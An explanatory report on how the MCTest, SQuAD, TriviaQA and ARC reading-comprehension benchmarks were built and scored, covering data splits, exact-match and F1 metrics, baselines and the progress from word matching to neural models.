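# MCTest, SQuAD, TriviaQA and ARC: how early reading-comprehension benchmarks were built and what their scores showed

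## What is a reading-comprehension test for machines, and how is it scored?

In language technology, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about an accompanying text. Schools use such exercises to find out whether a child has understood a story, and computer scientists borrowed them to test programs. They give a program a text, ask it questions and count the right answers. Between 2013 and 2018, four collections of questions, or datasets, set much of the standard for judging whether machines understood what they read. They are MCTest, from Microsoft Research; SQuAD, from Stanford University; TriviaQA, from the University of Washington; and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle.

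### Passage, question and key

An item in such a test normally has a passage, a question about it, and a key, which is the answer or answers counted as correct. *MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013) includes a story about a badly behaved turtle called James, who orders fifteen bags of fries, does not pay, and heads home. The question is what James did after he ordered the fries, and the options are that he went to the grocery store, went home without paying, ate the fries, or made up his mind to be a better turtle. The second is the key. Someone who had not read the story would probably choose the third, and a program that only matched words would find some words from every option in the story.

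Researchers divide the items into three sets. A system learns from the training set, and its developers check their work on the development set and keep the test set for the final score. Without this division, a program could score well by memorising answers, and developers could tune it, perhaps unintentionally, to the questions used for the final score. In the notes packed with the MCTest data, Richardson and colleagues tell users to run the test set only once, and they distribute its answers in a separate archive so that nobody opens them early.

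How the data is divided also matters. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) split its data by Wikipedia article rather than by question, with 80% of articles for training and 10% each for development and test, so no test question concerns an article that a system has trained on. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) divided ARC into 3,370 training questions, 869 development questions and 3,548 test questions, which makes the test set the largest of the three.

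### Four answer formats and what they cost to grade

*A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) lists the usual formats: multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank, span and free answer. Each requires human labour at a different point, and much of the history of these datasets consists of people trying to avoid that labour.

Multiple-choice tests are very easy to grade. The score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and no person has to judge the answers. Richardson and colleagues chose the format for that reason, contrasting it with essays and with some tasks at the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation of search and question-answering systems, where people had to grade the output afterwards. The effort goes instead into writing plausible wrong options. Current language models have made grading slightly harder again, since they tend to write out their reasoning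 before they choose. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) put ARC questions to models that reason in this way and used two extraction routines, one strict and one flexible, to find the chosen option in the text.

A program can make a fill-in-the-blank question, also called a cloze question, by deleting a word or name from a sentence. It can then score an answer by comparing it with the deleted text. Because no one has to write the questions or read the answers, a dataset can contain a million questions. The drawback is that a person wouldn't ask a question in this form.

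A span is an unbroken stretch of words copied from the passage. The system returns where the answer starts and ends, and a program compares those words with the answer key. Rajpurkar and colleagues name easy grading as an important benefit of the format. But spans rule out questions whose answers don't appear in the passage, such as MCTest's "How many candies did Susan eat?", where the reader has to add up the total.

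Free answers, in which the system may write anything, are the closest to ordinary questions and the hardest to grade. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020) notes that grading them is not trivial and differs from dataset to dataset. For years the usual metrics were ROUGE and BLEU, which *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) lists as standard for this format. Both count the words and word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, so a correct answer in different words scores badly. Researchers now often use a language model to grade answers instead. In *ListQA* (2026), people and a model graded the same 3,313 parts of list answers and agreed on 92.8% of them. Scores computed from the two sets of grades correlated at 0.965, and the model was slightly stricter. Those were factual questions with no passage attached, but grading them also requires recognising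 a correct answer in different words.

### Exact match and F1

SQuAD and TriviaQA use the same two scores. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match (EM) is the share of predictions identical to an accepted answer. A single prediction scores 1 or 0.

F1 gives credit for overlap. It treats the prediction and the key as loose bags of words, without regard to order, and combines two fractions:

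precision = shared words / words in the prediction

recall = shared words / words in the key

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the key is "monsoon trough" and a system answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Leaving out "the", two of the answer's four words are in the key, so precision is 2/4. Both words of the key are in the answer, so recall is 2/2. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, while EM is 0. The example comes from Rajpurkar and colleagues, who found that when two people answered the same SQuAD question differently, the difference was mostly in inessential words like these.

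F1 combines precision and recall because a system can easily score high on either one alone. Returning the whole passage would give perfect recall but almost no precision. Returning a single word likely to be in the answer would often give high precision but low recall.

When a question has several accepted answers, the grader uses the best match among them, then averages the scores over all questions. If the key for the example had also listed "movement of the monsoon trough", the same prediction would have scored 1 on both measures. The number of accepted answers therefore affects the score, and it varies by dataset. SQuAD has at least three human answers for every development and test question. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) accepts any alternative name that Wikipedia lists for an answer with its own article, but only one form of a number or a free phrase.

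Joshi and colleagues read 100 TriviaQA predictions that had been marked wrong. In 18 of them, the answer key or the all-or-nothing marking was at least partly at fault: three were valid answers missing from the key, three were marked against a mistaken key, and twelve were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) used language models to regrade answers on four datasets. The models gave higher scores than either EM or F1, and a comparison with human judgements indicated that the EM and F1 scores were too low.

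EM is therefore best read as a low estimate. F1 is harder to interpret because it can be too low or too high. "Napoleonic" earns 0.67, the same score as the monsoon answer with its harmless extra words. "David Hume" would earn 0.5 against the key "David Bevington", even though that is the wrong man.

### Chance level and baselines

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would earn, which is 25% on average for questions with four options. On ARC, Clark and colleagues give a system one point for choosing the correct option, or 1/k of a point if it chooses k options and one of them is correct. A program that selects every option on every question therefore scores 25.02%, not exactly 25%, because a few questions have three or five options.

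A guesser's score also varies by chance. Over n four-option questions, its standard error is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / n. For the 1,172 test questions in the harder part of ARC, this is about 1.3 points, and roughly doubling it gives the 95% margin of ±2.5 points that Clark and colleagues report. A score of 27% on that set therefore doesn't show that a system does better than guessing. The margin is about ±5.5 points for the smaller of MCTest's two test sets, which has only 240 questions.

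Random guessing rarely works when the answer can be any span of the passage. A passage of 122 words, which Joshi and colleagues give as the average for SQuAD, contains 7,503 different spans. Rajpurkar and colleagues made guessing easier by limiting their random baseline to grammatical phrases, but it still scored only 1.3% EM and 4.3% F1. A random baseline reached 12.7% EM on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA. It chose among the subjects of the Wikipedia articles supplied with each question, fewer than two on average, and preferred one that the question did not already mention. Its guesses were therefore not purely random, since the answer is quite often the title of one of those articles.

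Random guessing is the weakest comparison for a system's score. A better one is a baseline, a simple method whose score shows how much of the test can be done without a more sophisticated method. One of the SQuAD baselines finds the sentence that shares the most words and word pairs with the question, then picks a phrase from it by counting matching words nearby. It scored 12.5% EM and 19.7% F1. A system with 25% F1 would be about twenty points above guessing but only about five above this baseline, and the second gap is the one that matters for judging whether the system can read.

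### Deep Read and the million blanks

The idea of giving machines a school exam is older than any of the four datasets. For *Deep Read*, Hirschman, Light and colleagues (1999) bought a set of remedial reading exercises for American pupils in grades 3 to 6. The set had about 60 short news-like stories for development and 60 for testing, each followed by who, what, when, where and why questions. They chose these exercises because they already existed, came with an answer key and offered a way to compare the results with children's.

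Their program treated every sentence as a bag of words and returned the one that shared the most words with the question. Since a story had about 20 sentences, a random guess would be right 4–5% of the time. Word matching, helped by tools that recognised names and resolved pronouns, found the right sentence 30–40% of the time. "Why" questions were by far the hardest, at around 20%.

Some answers were already hard to grade. One question asks for the name of the national library, and the key is "Library of Congress". The story says that the Library of Congress was built for all the people, and then that "it was our national library". The first sentence has seven content words, including both of the key's, so its recall is 2/2 and its precision is 2/7, but it does not really answer the question. The second does, but only for a reader who knows what "it" refers to. Whoever listed the acceptable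 sentences left such cases blank. They made up 11% of the test, so no system could score above 89% on the measure that used this list.

A hundred and twenty stories were also far too few to train the statistical models that came later. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind got around this shortage by using articles from the CNN and *Daily Mail* news sites, which printed bullet-point summaries beside them. A program deleted one name from a bullet point, and the task was to restore it from the article. This produced about 1.4 million questions without anyone having to write them.

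A system could have filled the blank without using the article. Given a *Daily Mail* headline about a bra that helps to "beat breast X", any program trained on the newspaper would supply "cancer". Hermann's group therefore replaced every name with a numbered marker. *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reprints one of the resulting questions, in which the system must identify the producer who "will not press charges against ent212". It can do this only by searching the passage for the marker that fits.

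Looking in the passage turned out not to require much reading. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, went through 100 of the CNN questions by hand:

| What the question needed | Questions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Matching the words around the blank | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 |
| Following a partial clue | 19 |
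| Combining several sentences | 2 |
| Nothing would help: the program that inserted the markers had confused who was who | 8 |
| Too ambiguous or too hard for a person | 17 |

Only two of the 100 sampled questions required combining sentences, and 25 were more or less unanswerable, so the practical limit was about 75%, plus lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues then built a fairly simple neural network that scored 73.6% on the CNN questions and 76.6% on those from the *Daily Mail*. They concluded that systems had almost reached the ceiling, when the dataset was only a year old. A sample of 100 is too small to locate the ceiling precisely (the margin on the 25% is eight or nine points either way), but the network's results on the same sample support their conclusion. It correctly answered 52 of the 54 questions in the first two rows and 4 of the 25 in the last two.

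### The four datasets

SQuAD was meant to be as large as the automatically generated datasets, but with questions written by people. The table compares it with the other three benchmarks.

| Dataset | Year | Source of questions | Answer format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 2013 | Paid online workers, about stories they wrote themselves | Multiple choice, four options | 2,640 questions on 660 stories |
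| SQuAD | 2016 | Paid online workers, about Wikipedia paragraphs | Span | 107,785 questions |
| TriviaQA | 2017 | Trivia and quiz-league websites | Short text that occurs in the supplied documents | 95,956 questions |
| ARC | 2018 | School science exams | Multiple choice, usually four options | 7,787 questions |

Unlike the other three tests, ARC gives no passage with its questions, so strictly speaking it is not a reading-comprehension test. Clark and colleagues provide a collection of 14 million science-related sentences that systems can search, but using it is optional. This report includes ARC because they designed it in response to the others, arguing that surface cues were usually enough to find the answers in earlier datasets.

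ARC is easily confused with a better-known but unrelated benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In each of its visual puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet made 1,000 of these puzzles by hand and, as *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains, deliberately kept language out of them. The series continues as ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its third version, which replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive environments. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. In recent tables of results, "ARC-Challenge" means the harder part of the science exam and "ARC-AGI" means Chollet's puzzles.

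## How was MCTest built, and how far did word matching get on it?

Hirschman and colleagues bought their stories for Deep Read from a publisher and got only about 120. For MCTest, Richardson and colleagues wanted material they could give away and keep adding to, so they paid people to write it through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for small fees. This was easier to scale up than hiring teachers, and having many authors would also add variety.

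### Fiction in simple words

Each worker wrote a story of 150 to 300 words for a young schoolchild, then four questions with four options each. The story had to be fiction so that a program couldn't look up the answers elsewhere. A program can find the location of the Taj Mahal on many web pages, but it can find what James the turtle did after he ordered his fries only in the story.

Workers could write about anything from spaceships to cowboys, but only in simple words. As they typed, the form compared each word with a list of about 8,000 words that a seven-year-old probably knows. It marked any other word in red, and the writer had to replace it before submitting the story. Capitalised words were exempt so that characters could have names. Richardson and colleagues wanted to leave the subject open without requiring a system to know about politics or technology, though it would still need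 some common sense.

Multiple-choice questions were easy to grade and let writers ask about things that no single sentence in the story contained. Richardson and colleagues required at least two such questions per story, hoping that word matching alone would not be enough. The only check relied on the writers' own judgment. They marked each question as needing one sentence or several, and the form counted the marks.

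### MC160 and MC500

Workers earned $2.50 for each story and its questions. The median worker took 22 minutes, which comes to $6.82 an hour, about five times the median wage that an earlier study found on the site.

Richardson and colleagues collected the stories in two rounds. They read all 160 stories in the first round, MC160, and corrected two thirds of them by hand, usually for grammar. Correcting thousands of stories this way would be impractical, so for the second round, MC500, they tried to collect stories that needed less editing.

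First, the researchers gave prospective writers a grammar test of 20 sentences, half of them containing a common mistake such as "you're" for "your", and admitted those who judged at least 80% correctly. To see whether this helped, they mixed ten stories by people who had passed with ten by people who had not taken the test, and graded them blind from 1 to 5. The stories by people who had passed averaged 4.3, and the others averaged 3.2. The test also seemed to reduce the share of stories about animals, from 73% to 30% in the larger batches from which these twenty came. For further variety, the researchers gave each MC500 writer 15 random nouns to use or ignore.

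Next, ten other workers rated each story for 15 cents apiece and answered its questions. Richardson and colleagues excluded the few raters who got less than 80% right. They then reviewed the 40 lowest-rated stories and removed two. They also reviewed the 29 questions that at least five raters had missed or called unclear, and fixed 21. The review took one person one day. Including the writer's fee, each finished story cost $4.00, or about $2,000 for all of MC500. The grammar was still slightly worse than in the hand-corrected MC160, but the raters found no other significant difference.

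The MC500 form also had a new rule that whenever the right answer appears in the story, at least two wrong options must appear there too. If only the right answer appeared, a program could pick it without reading the question. One question asks for the name of the troublesome turtle, and all four options (Fries, Pudding, James and Jane) occur in the story. The rule does not apply when the right answer is not in the story, as with a total that the reader has to add up.

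### Two ways of matching words

Richardson and colleagues wrote two simple programs to see how many questions word matching could answer. The first, the sliding window, scores each option as follows:

1. Put the words of the question and the option into one set.
2. Move a window along the story, as many words long as the set has members.
3. At each position, add up the weights of the words in the window that belong to the set.
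4. Keep the highest total.

Words that are rarer in the story count for more. The weight of a word is log(1 + 1/c), where c is the number of times it occurs in the story. Using natural logarithms, a word that occurs once weighs 0.69, while "the", which occurs eight times in the turtle story, weighs 0.12.

The window misses connections between distant parts of the story, so the second program measures the distance in the story between the question's content words and the option's. It divides this distance by one less than the story's length. An option with no content words in the story gets a distance of 1, the worst possible. The combined baseline subtracts the distance from the window score and picks the option with the highest result.

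The question about the fries shows how word matching can fail. The story has 166 words, counting each contraction as one, and the question's content words are "James", "ordered" and "fries".

| Option | Window score | Shortest distance (2013 formula) | Average distance (corrected formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| went to the grocery store | 2.75 | 18 words | 22 words |
| went home without paying (key) | 2.21 | 7 words | 10 words |
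| ate them | 1.64 | 12 words | 20 words |
| made up his mind to be a better turtle | 5.01 | 2 words | 24.7 words |

The last option scores highest by a wide margin because the story ends with the same words, so an 18-word window contains the whole phrase plus "after" and "James". The correct answer comes third because its writer paraphrased the story, in which James "headed home" and "didn't pay". Its best window matches only "ordered", "fries", "home" and one "he".

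The distance formula in the 2013 paper leads to the same mistake, because it takes the shortest distance between any question word and any option word, and "James" is two words from "turtle" in the opening sentence. That formula was an error in the paper. The intended formula finds the nearest option word for each question word and averages the distances, which ranks the correct answer first. But after division by 165, the correct answer's advantage over the last option is only 0.09, too little to offset the 2.8 points by which it trails on the window score.

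### The first scores and their correction

The combined baseline scored 66.25% on the full MC160 test set and 56.67% on the full MC500 test set, compared with 25% for guessing on either. On MC500, it did almost as well on questions that needed several sentences (56.10%) as on the others (57.35%), so requiring such questions had not prevented word matching from working.

Richardson and colleagues also tried a more sophisticated program, BIUTEE, which estimates whether one text implies another. They combined each question with each answer option into a statement, such as "James pulled pudding off of the shelves in the grocery store", and chose the one that BIUTEE rated most likely to follow from the story. BIUTEE scored lower than word matching on both sets, but combining the two gave the best results.

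They later published corrected scores on the project's results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*:

| System | MC160, 2013 | MC160, corrected | MC500, 2013 | MC500, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 55.83% | 58.26% | 51.50% | 54.28% |
| Window and distance | 66.25% | 68.02% | 56.67% | 59.93% |
| BIUTEE | 59.79% | 57.92% | 53.52% | 55.01% |
| All combined | 67.60% | 69.27% | 60.83% | 63.33% |

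Besides repairing the distance formula, they changed how they scored ties. In 2013 a coin flip had decided between options with equal scores. Now, if three options tie and one of them is right, the system gets a third of a point. With this source of noise gone, they could see on the development sets that distance deserved more weight, and they multiplied it by 10 for MC160 and 11 for MC500. (This would not have rescued the turtle question, where the last option still beats the key by 3.37 to 1.55.)

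The sliding window does not use distance, so its rise of almost three points on MC500 must come mainly from the ties. Breaking ties at random would earn the same as partial credit on average, which suggests that the original score was partly bad luck. Several of the advances that researchers reported on MCTest over the next three years were smaller than that rise.

### Better matching

In *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015) showed how much word matching itself could be improved. They ran windows of every length from 2 to 30 words over the story and added up the scores. They also reduced words to their stems and, for some types of question, replaced pronouns with the names they referred to. If the main verb of a question was negated, as in "What did James not eat for dinner?", their program reversed the scores to favour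 the option that matched least. With these changes, word matching scored 72.19% on MC160 and 62.67% on MC500, and adding BIUTEE's scores raised the results to 74.27% and 65.96%.

"Why" questions, the hardest kind for Deep Read, were among the easiest for this program, which got 81% of them right on MC500. This may be because the options supply the possible reasons, so the program only has to find the one the story mentions. It did much worse when matching words was not enough. Despite the special rule, it correctly answered only 10 of the 29 MC500 questions with a negation, and it got 48% on questions involving numbers, many of which require counting characters or objects.

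The varied windows raised accuracy by 3.2 points on the MC160 training and development questions but by only 0.6 points on the MC500 ones. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to the rule about wrong options. This is plausible because the stories in both sets are about equally long and clear. If they are right, a simple automatic check made the test noticeably harder for word matching.

In 2013, Richardson and colleagues suggested a stronger check. Existing question-answering systems could run while the workers were writing, and the form could reject any question the systems answered too easily. Each new set would then become harder as the systems improved, while raters checked that people could still answer it. They also considered timing the raters and dropping questions they answered too quickly. They promised more stories if researchers used the test, but the dataset stayed at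 660 stories.

Researchers made further progress by combining word matching with grammatical and semantic analysis. In 2015, Mrinmaya Sachan and colleagues, including Richardson, reached 67.83% on MC500 with a program that learned to align each question and option with pieces of the story. Hai Wang and colleagues took the original baseline, added information about sentence structure, word meanings and who did what to whom, and got 69.94%. The highest MC500 score on the results page, which lists nothing after 2016, is 71.00%, from a neural network that started out as a word matcher.

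### Too few questions to learn from

The sliding window needs no training, but a neural network has to learn from examples which patterns matter, and MCTest has only 1,480 training questions. Hill, Bordes and colleagues wrote in *The Goldilocks Principle* (2015) that it was very difficult to train statistical models on MCTest alone. Their fill-in-the-blank test, made automatically from children's books, had 669,343 training questions, about 450 times as many.

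The first neural results were poor. In *Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Network for Machine Comprehension*, Yin, Ebert and Schütze (2016) tested the Attentive Reader, which Hermann's group had built for the CNN and *Daily Mail* questions. It scored 41.9% on MC500. Their own network scored 52.9%, still below the 2013 baseline.

Trischler, Ye and colleagues (2016) reported the 71.00% in *A Parallel-Hierarchical Model for Machine Comprehension on Sparse Data*. They used small networks, set up to compare words sensibly even before training. Adding up ready-made numerical representations of the words and comparing the totals for question and story got more than half of the questions right. Training improved on this, but it did not work at all without the initial setup.

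Trischler and colleagues' program also compared groups of two or three neighbouring sentences with the question, and its score fell to 66.51% without this step. They wrote that the step imitated reasoning by putting important sentences side by side. They thought MCTest was too simple, and almost certainly too small, for a model to learn real reasoning from it.

Adding training data from another dataset raised scores considerably. Chung, Lee and Glass (2017), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Transfer Learning for Question Answering*, used MovieQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about film plots with 9,848 training examples. A network trained only on MovieQA scored 61.5% on MC500, five points more than the same network trained on MCTest. Training on MovieQA first and MCTest afterwards gave 72.3% when the second stage adjusted only the last two layers. Adjusting all the layers gave only 67.7%,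 probably because the network fitted too closely to MCTest's few training examples.

Pretrained language models, which learn from large amounts of ordinary text before they see any test questions, did not immediately solve MCTest. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with General Reading Strategies*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2018) further trained GPT, OpenAI's first such model, on MCTest. It scored 52.0% on MC500, again below word matching. They then tried training it on RACE, a collection of almost 100,000 questions from school language exams, before training it on MCTest. They also marked the words in the story that occurred in the question or answer option. With these and other changes, it reached 78.7%.

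A year later, the scores were close to those of the human raters. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *MMM*, tested Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. They gave both models extra training on RACE and on pairs of sentences where one may or may not imply the other.

| Model | Question training | MC160 | MC500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Yin and colleagues | MCTest | 63.1% | 52.9% |
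| Network of Trischler and colleagues | MCTest, starting from word matching | 74.58% | 71.00% |
| Network of Chung and colleagues | MCTest | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| The same, best versions | MovieQA, then MCTest | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT, tested by Sun and colleagues | MCTest | 58.8% | 52.0% |
| The same, with reading strategies | RACE, then MCTest | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| BERT (large), tested by Jin and colleagues | MCTest | 65.0% | 75.2% |
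| RoBERTa (large), same tests | MCTest | 81.7% | 90.5% |
| RoBERTa (large), same tests | Sentence pairs, RACE and MCTest | 97.1% | 95.3% |

BERT and RoBERTa did worse on MC160 than on MC500 when trained only on MCTest, although MC160 is easier for word matching. Jin and colleagues blamed MC160's training set of only 280 questions, and the gap did disappear once the models also trained on other questions. But results can vary a lot with so few examples. In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that BERT scored higher on MC160 (74.7%) than on MC500 (69.3%) and still relied heavily on keywords.

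By then MCTest was becoming more useful as training material than as a test. In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) trained one model on eight datasets, including MCTest, to answer questions in several formats. In *UnifiedQA-v2*, Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi (2022) used 20 datasets. The largest UnifiedQA model scored 95.0% on MCTest's 320 development questions and the largest UnifiedQA-v2 model scored 95.6%, a difference of two questions.

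## How was SQuAD built, and what did copying the answer from the passage make easy?

Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted human-written questions on the scale of the automatically generated datasets, so they dropped MCTest's original stories and wrong options, which had taken a lot of work. They took passages from Wikipedia and required every answer to be a span of the passage.

### Three stages of collection

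The researchers drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure of importance based on links between pages. They removed images and tables, split the articles into paragraphs, and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters. This left 23,215 paragraphs on subjects ranging from musical celebrities to abstract concepts.

In the second stage, experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada wrote the questions. For each paragraph, they wrote up to five questions and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The researchers allowed about four minutes per paragraph and paid $9 an hour, or 12 cents a question for someone who wrote all five. MCTest had cost about a dollar a question, although that price included the stories and their ratings.

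Above each paragraph, workers saw a reminder to avoid its words and phrases, along with encouragement to ask hard questions. The form also disabled copying and pasting, but workers could still retype phrases because the paragraph stayed visible.

The third stage added at least two more answers to each question, in the development and test sets only. Other workers saw the paragraphs and questions and highlighted the shortest answer they could find, at a suggested speed of five questions in two minutes. They could leave a question unanswered if no span answered it, and at least one worker did so for 2.6% of the questions.

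SQuAD contained 107,785 questions, about 40 times as many as MCTest. A slightly revised version, 1.1, followed within months and produced similar scores. Unlike MCTest's creators, the Stanford group kept the test set private, so other researchers had to submit their systems to get a test score.

### What the rules made easier

Answers copied from the passage are easy to grade, and nobody has to write wrong options because the rest of the passage supplies thousands of them. But most of these are fragments that a system can easily rule out. For a question beginning with "when", the plausible answers are the dates, and a paragraph may contain only two or three.

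The span rule also makes the score depend on the passage's wording. This mattered little when every system copied its answers, but current language models often rephrase them. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) gives the example of a passage about the travelling salesman problem. The answer key has three versions of a phrase from the passage, including "round trip through all sites in Milan". A model that answers "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is right but scores 0 on EM and, at best, 0.57 on F1. When Sekharan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 10,000 questions from the later SQuAD 2.0, it scored 85.2% on EM. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 56.9% before training on SQuAD and 90.9% after. Part of what it learned was presumably how SQuAD's workers chose their spans.

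Showing writers the passage also affected how they worded their questions. Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) argue in *TyDi QA* that people who have just read an answer are primed to reuse its words and grammar. For their own dataset, they showed writers only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for questions that this excerpt did not answer. SQuAD reminded its writers to use other words, but this had a limited effect. Some overlap is unavoidable because a question has to name its subject, but SQuAD has more than OneStopQA, another reading test with passages of similar length. According to *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025), an average of 53% of the words in a SQuAD question also occur in its passage, compared with 46% for OneStopQA. The shares are 49% and 38% for content words, and 20% and 12% for pairs of neighbouring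 words.

Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) make a more direct comparison in *NewsQA*. Their question writers saw only the headline and summary points of a CNN article, and other workers then looked for the answers in the full text. To measure the effect, the researchers wrote a simple program to find the sentence containing the answer. It scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving rarer words more weight, and picks the one with the highest score. It found the right sentence for 79.4% of SQuAD questions and 35.4% of NewsQA questions. Length explains little of the gap, even though news articles are much longer than SQuAD passages. When the researchers joined neighbouring SQuAD paragraphs into texts of about 40 sentences, the program still found the right sentence 71.0% of the time.

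Every SQuAD question also has an answer in its passage, at least according to the person who wrote the question. A system therefore never has to decide whether the passage answers the question and can return the most promising phrase. For this reason, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) later added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions.

Finally, the system knows that the answer is in one short paragraph. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017), Danqi Chen and colleagues measured how much this helps. Their system, DrQA, reached 69.5% EM on the development set when given the right paragraph, 49.4% when given only the right article, and 27.1% when it had to search all of Wikipedia. Part of the drop came from the search, since the five articles DrQA retrieved contained the answer for only 77.8% of the questions. Part also came from the questions,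 some of which make little sense without their paragraph. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) gives the example of a question about which other AAA auto club, besides the one in Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide". A reader would need the paragraph to know which divide this means.

### The right sentence and the wrong phrase

The sliding window reached about 20% F1 on SQuAD. Rajpurkar and colleagues also built a logistic regression baseline, which scores each candidate answer by adding up the weights it has learned for that answer's features. This baseline reached 51.0% F1 and 40.4% EM on the test set.

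This model had 180 million features. Some counted the words a sentence shared with the question, as the sliding window does. Most recorded pairs of particular words or the grammatical path from a shared word to the candidate answer. For example, for the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", one feature linked "cause" in the question to "under" in the passage, where rain "falls under gravity". Many of these pairs were too specific to help with new questions. The model scored 91.7% F1 on its training questions but 51.0% on the development set.

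The model found the right sentence 79.3% of the time, and Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that most of the difficulty lay in finding the exact span within it. Of every 100 development questions, the model got about 60 wrong by exact match. It chose the wrong sentence for about 21 of these and the wrong phrase in the right sentence for the other 39 or so.

However, the model could choose only phrases that a grammar program had identified. These included just 77.3% of the correct answers, so it could not get an exact match on almost a quarter of the questions. Its 79.3% for finding the right sentence is also less impressive than it looks, because the simple program that Trischler and colleagues wrote did as well by adding up shared words, without any training. The 180 million features may still have helped the model choose a phrase.

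### How a network points to a span

Neural networks soon did much better, and the span format suited them. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, introduced BiDAF, one of the best-known examples. It works as follows:

1. Represent each word of the passage and question as a vector, a list of numbers, based on its spelling and on ready-made vectors in which related words are similar.
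2. Run a recurrent network, which reads word by word and keeps a running memory, over both texts in both directions. The vectors now reflect context, so "May" the month differs from "may" the verb.
3. Compute a similarity score for every pair of a passage word and a question word.
4. Use these scores as attention weights. For each passage word, average the question vectors, giving more weight to the more similar ones. Also average the passage vectors, giving more weight to words that closely resemble some word in the question.
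5. Run more recurrent layers over the passage, where each word's vector now includes information about the question.
6. Give each passage word one probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last.

If S(t, j) is the similarity between passage word t and question word j, the weight that t gives to j in step 4 is

a(t, j) = exp S(t, j) / Σₖ exp S(t, k)

where the sum runs over all the question words, so the weights for each passage word add up to 1. The network returns the span from word i to word j, with i no later than j, that has the highest product

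p_start(i) × p_end(j)

For a 122-word passage, the network produces 244 probabilities, a start and an end probability for each word, instead of scoring 7,503 spans separately. Training raises the probabilities of the answer's true first and last words by minimising −log p_start − log p_end, averaged over the training questions.

One question in the development set asks which articles of a regulation on the free movement of workers set out its main provisions. The key is "articles 1 to 7", copied from the passage. Suppose the network gives "1" a probability of 0.5 of starting the answer, "articles" a probability of 0.4, and "7" a probability of 0.9 of ending it. Multiplying the start and end probabilities gives 0.45 for "1 to 7" and 0.36 for "articles 1 to 7", so the network returns the shorter span. BiDAF actually answered "1 to 7", which scored 0 on EM and 0.86 on F1.

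About six months after SQuAD appeared, BiDAF scored 77.3% F1 on the test set, and a combination of 12 separately trained copies scored 81.1%. Seo and colleagues read 50 of BiDAF's errors and found that half were imprecise boundaries like the one above. Only one of the 50 questions needed several sentences to answer. BiDAF had also learned which types of answer go with which question words. After step 2, the passage words with vectors closest to that of "When" were mostly years, and many of those closest to "Where" were places.

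### Type and nearby words

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, suspected that networks like BiDAF did little more than this. They described a rule of thumb, which is to choose a phrase of the type the question asks for and prefer one with many of the question's words nearby. For example, one SQuAD question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage mentions building activity in palaces and churches in one sentence, then lists three examples in another, each followed by its dates in brackets. Fully understanding the answer requires connecting the two sentences, but a system can get it right just by picking the dates next to "St. Kazimierz Church".

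They built two systems around this rule. The first ignored word order except for the distance between a candidate answer and the question's words. The second, FastQA, was a recurrent network that received two extra numbers with each passage word. One was 1 if the word occurred in the question and 0 if not. The other measured the word's similarity to the question's words, so that synonyms and related forms counted too. Unlike BiDAF, FastQA had no layer that compared every passage word with every question word and passed the results on for further processing. The table shows the systems' results on the development set.

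| System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Logistic regression | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer type and nearby words, without a recurrent network | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| Recurrent network without the two extra numbers | 48.7% | 58.2% |
| The same, told which passage words occur in the question | 62.3% | 71.8% |
| The same, with both extra numbers | 65.5% | 74.9% |
| FastQA, which also uses spelling | 67.6% | 76.3% |
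| BiDAF | 67.7% | 77.3% |

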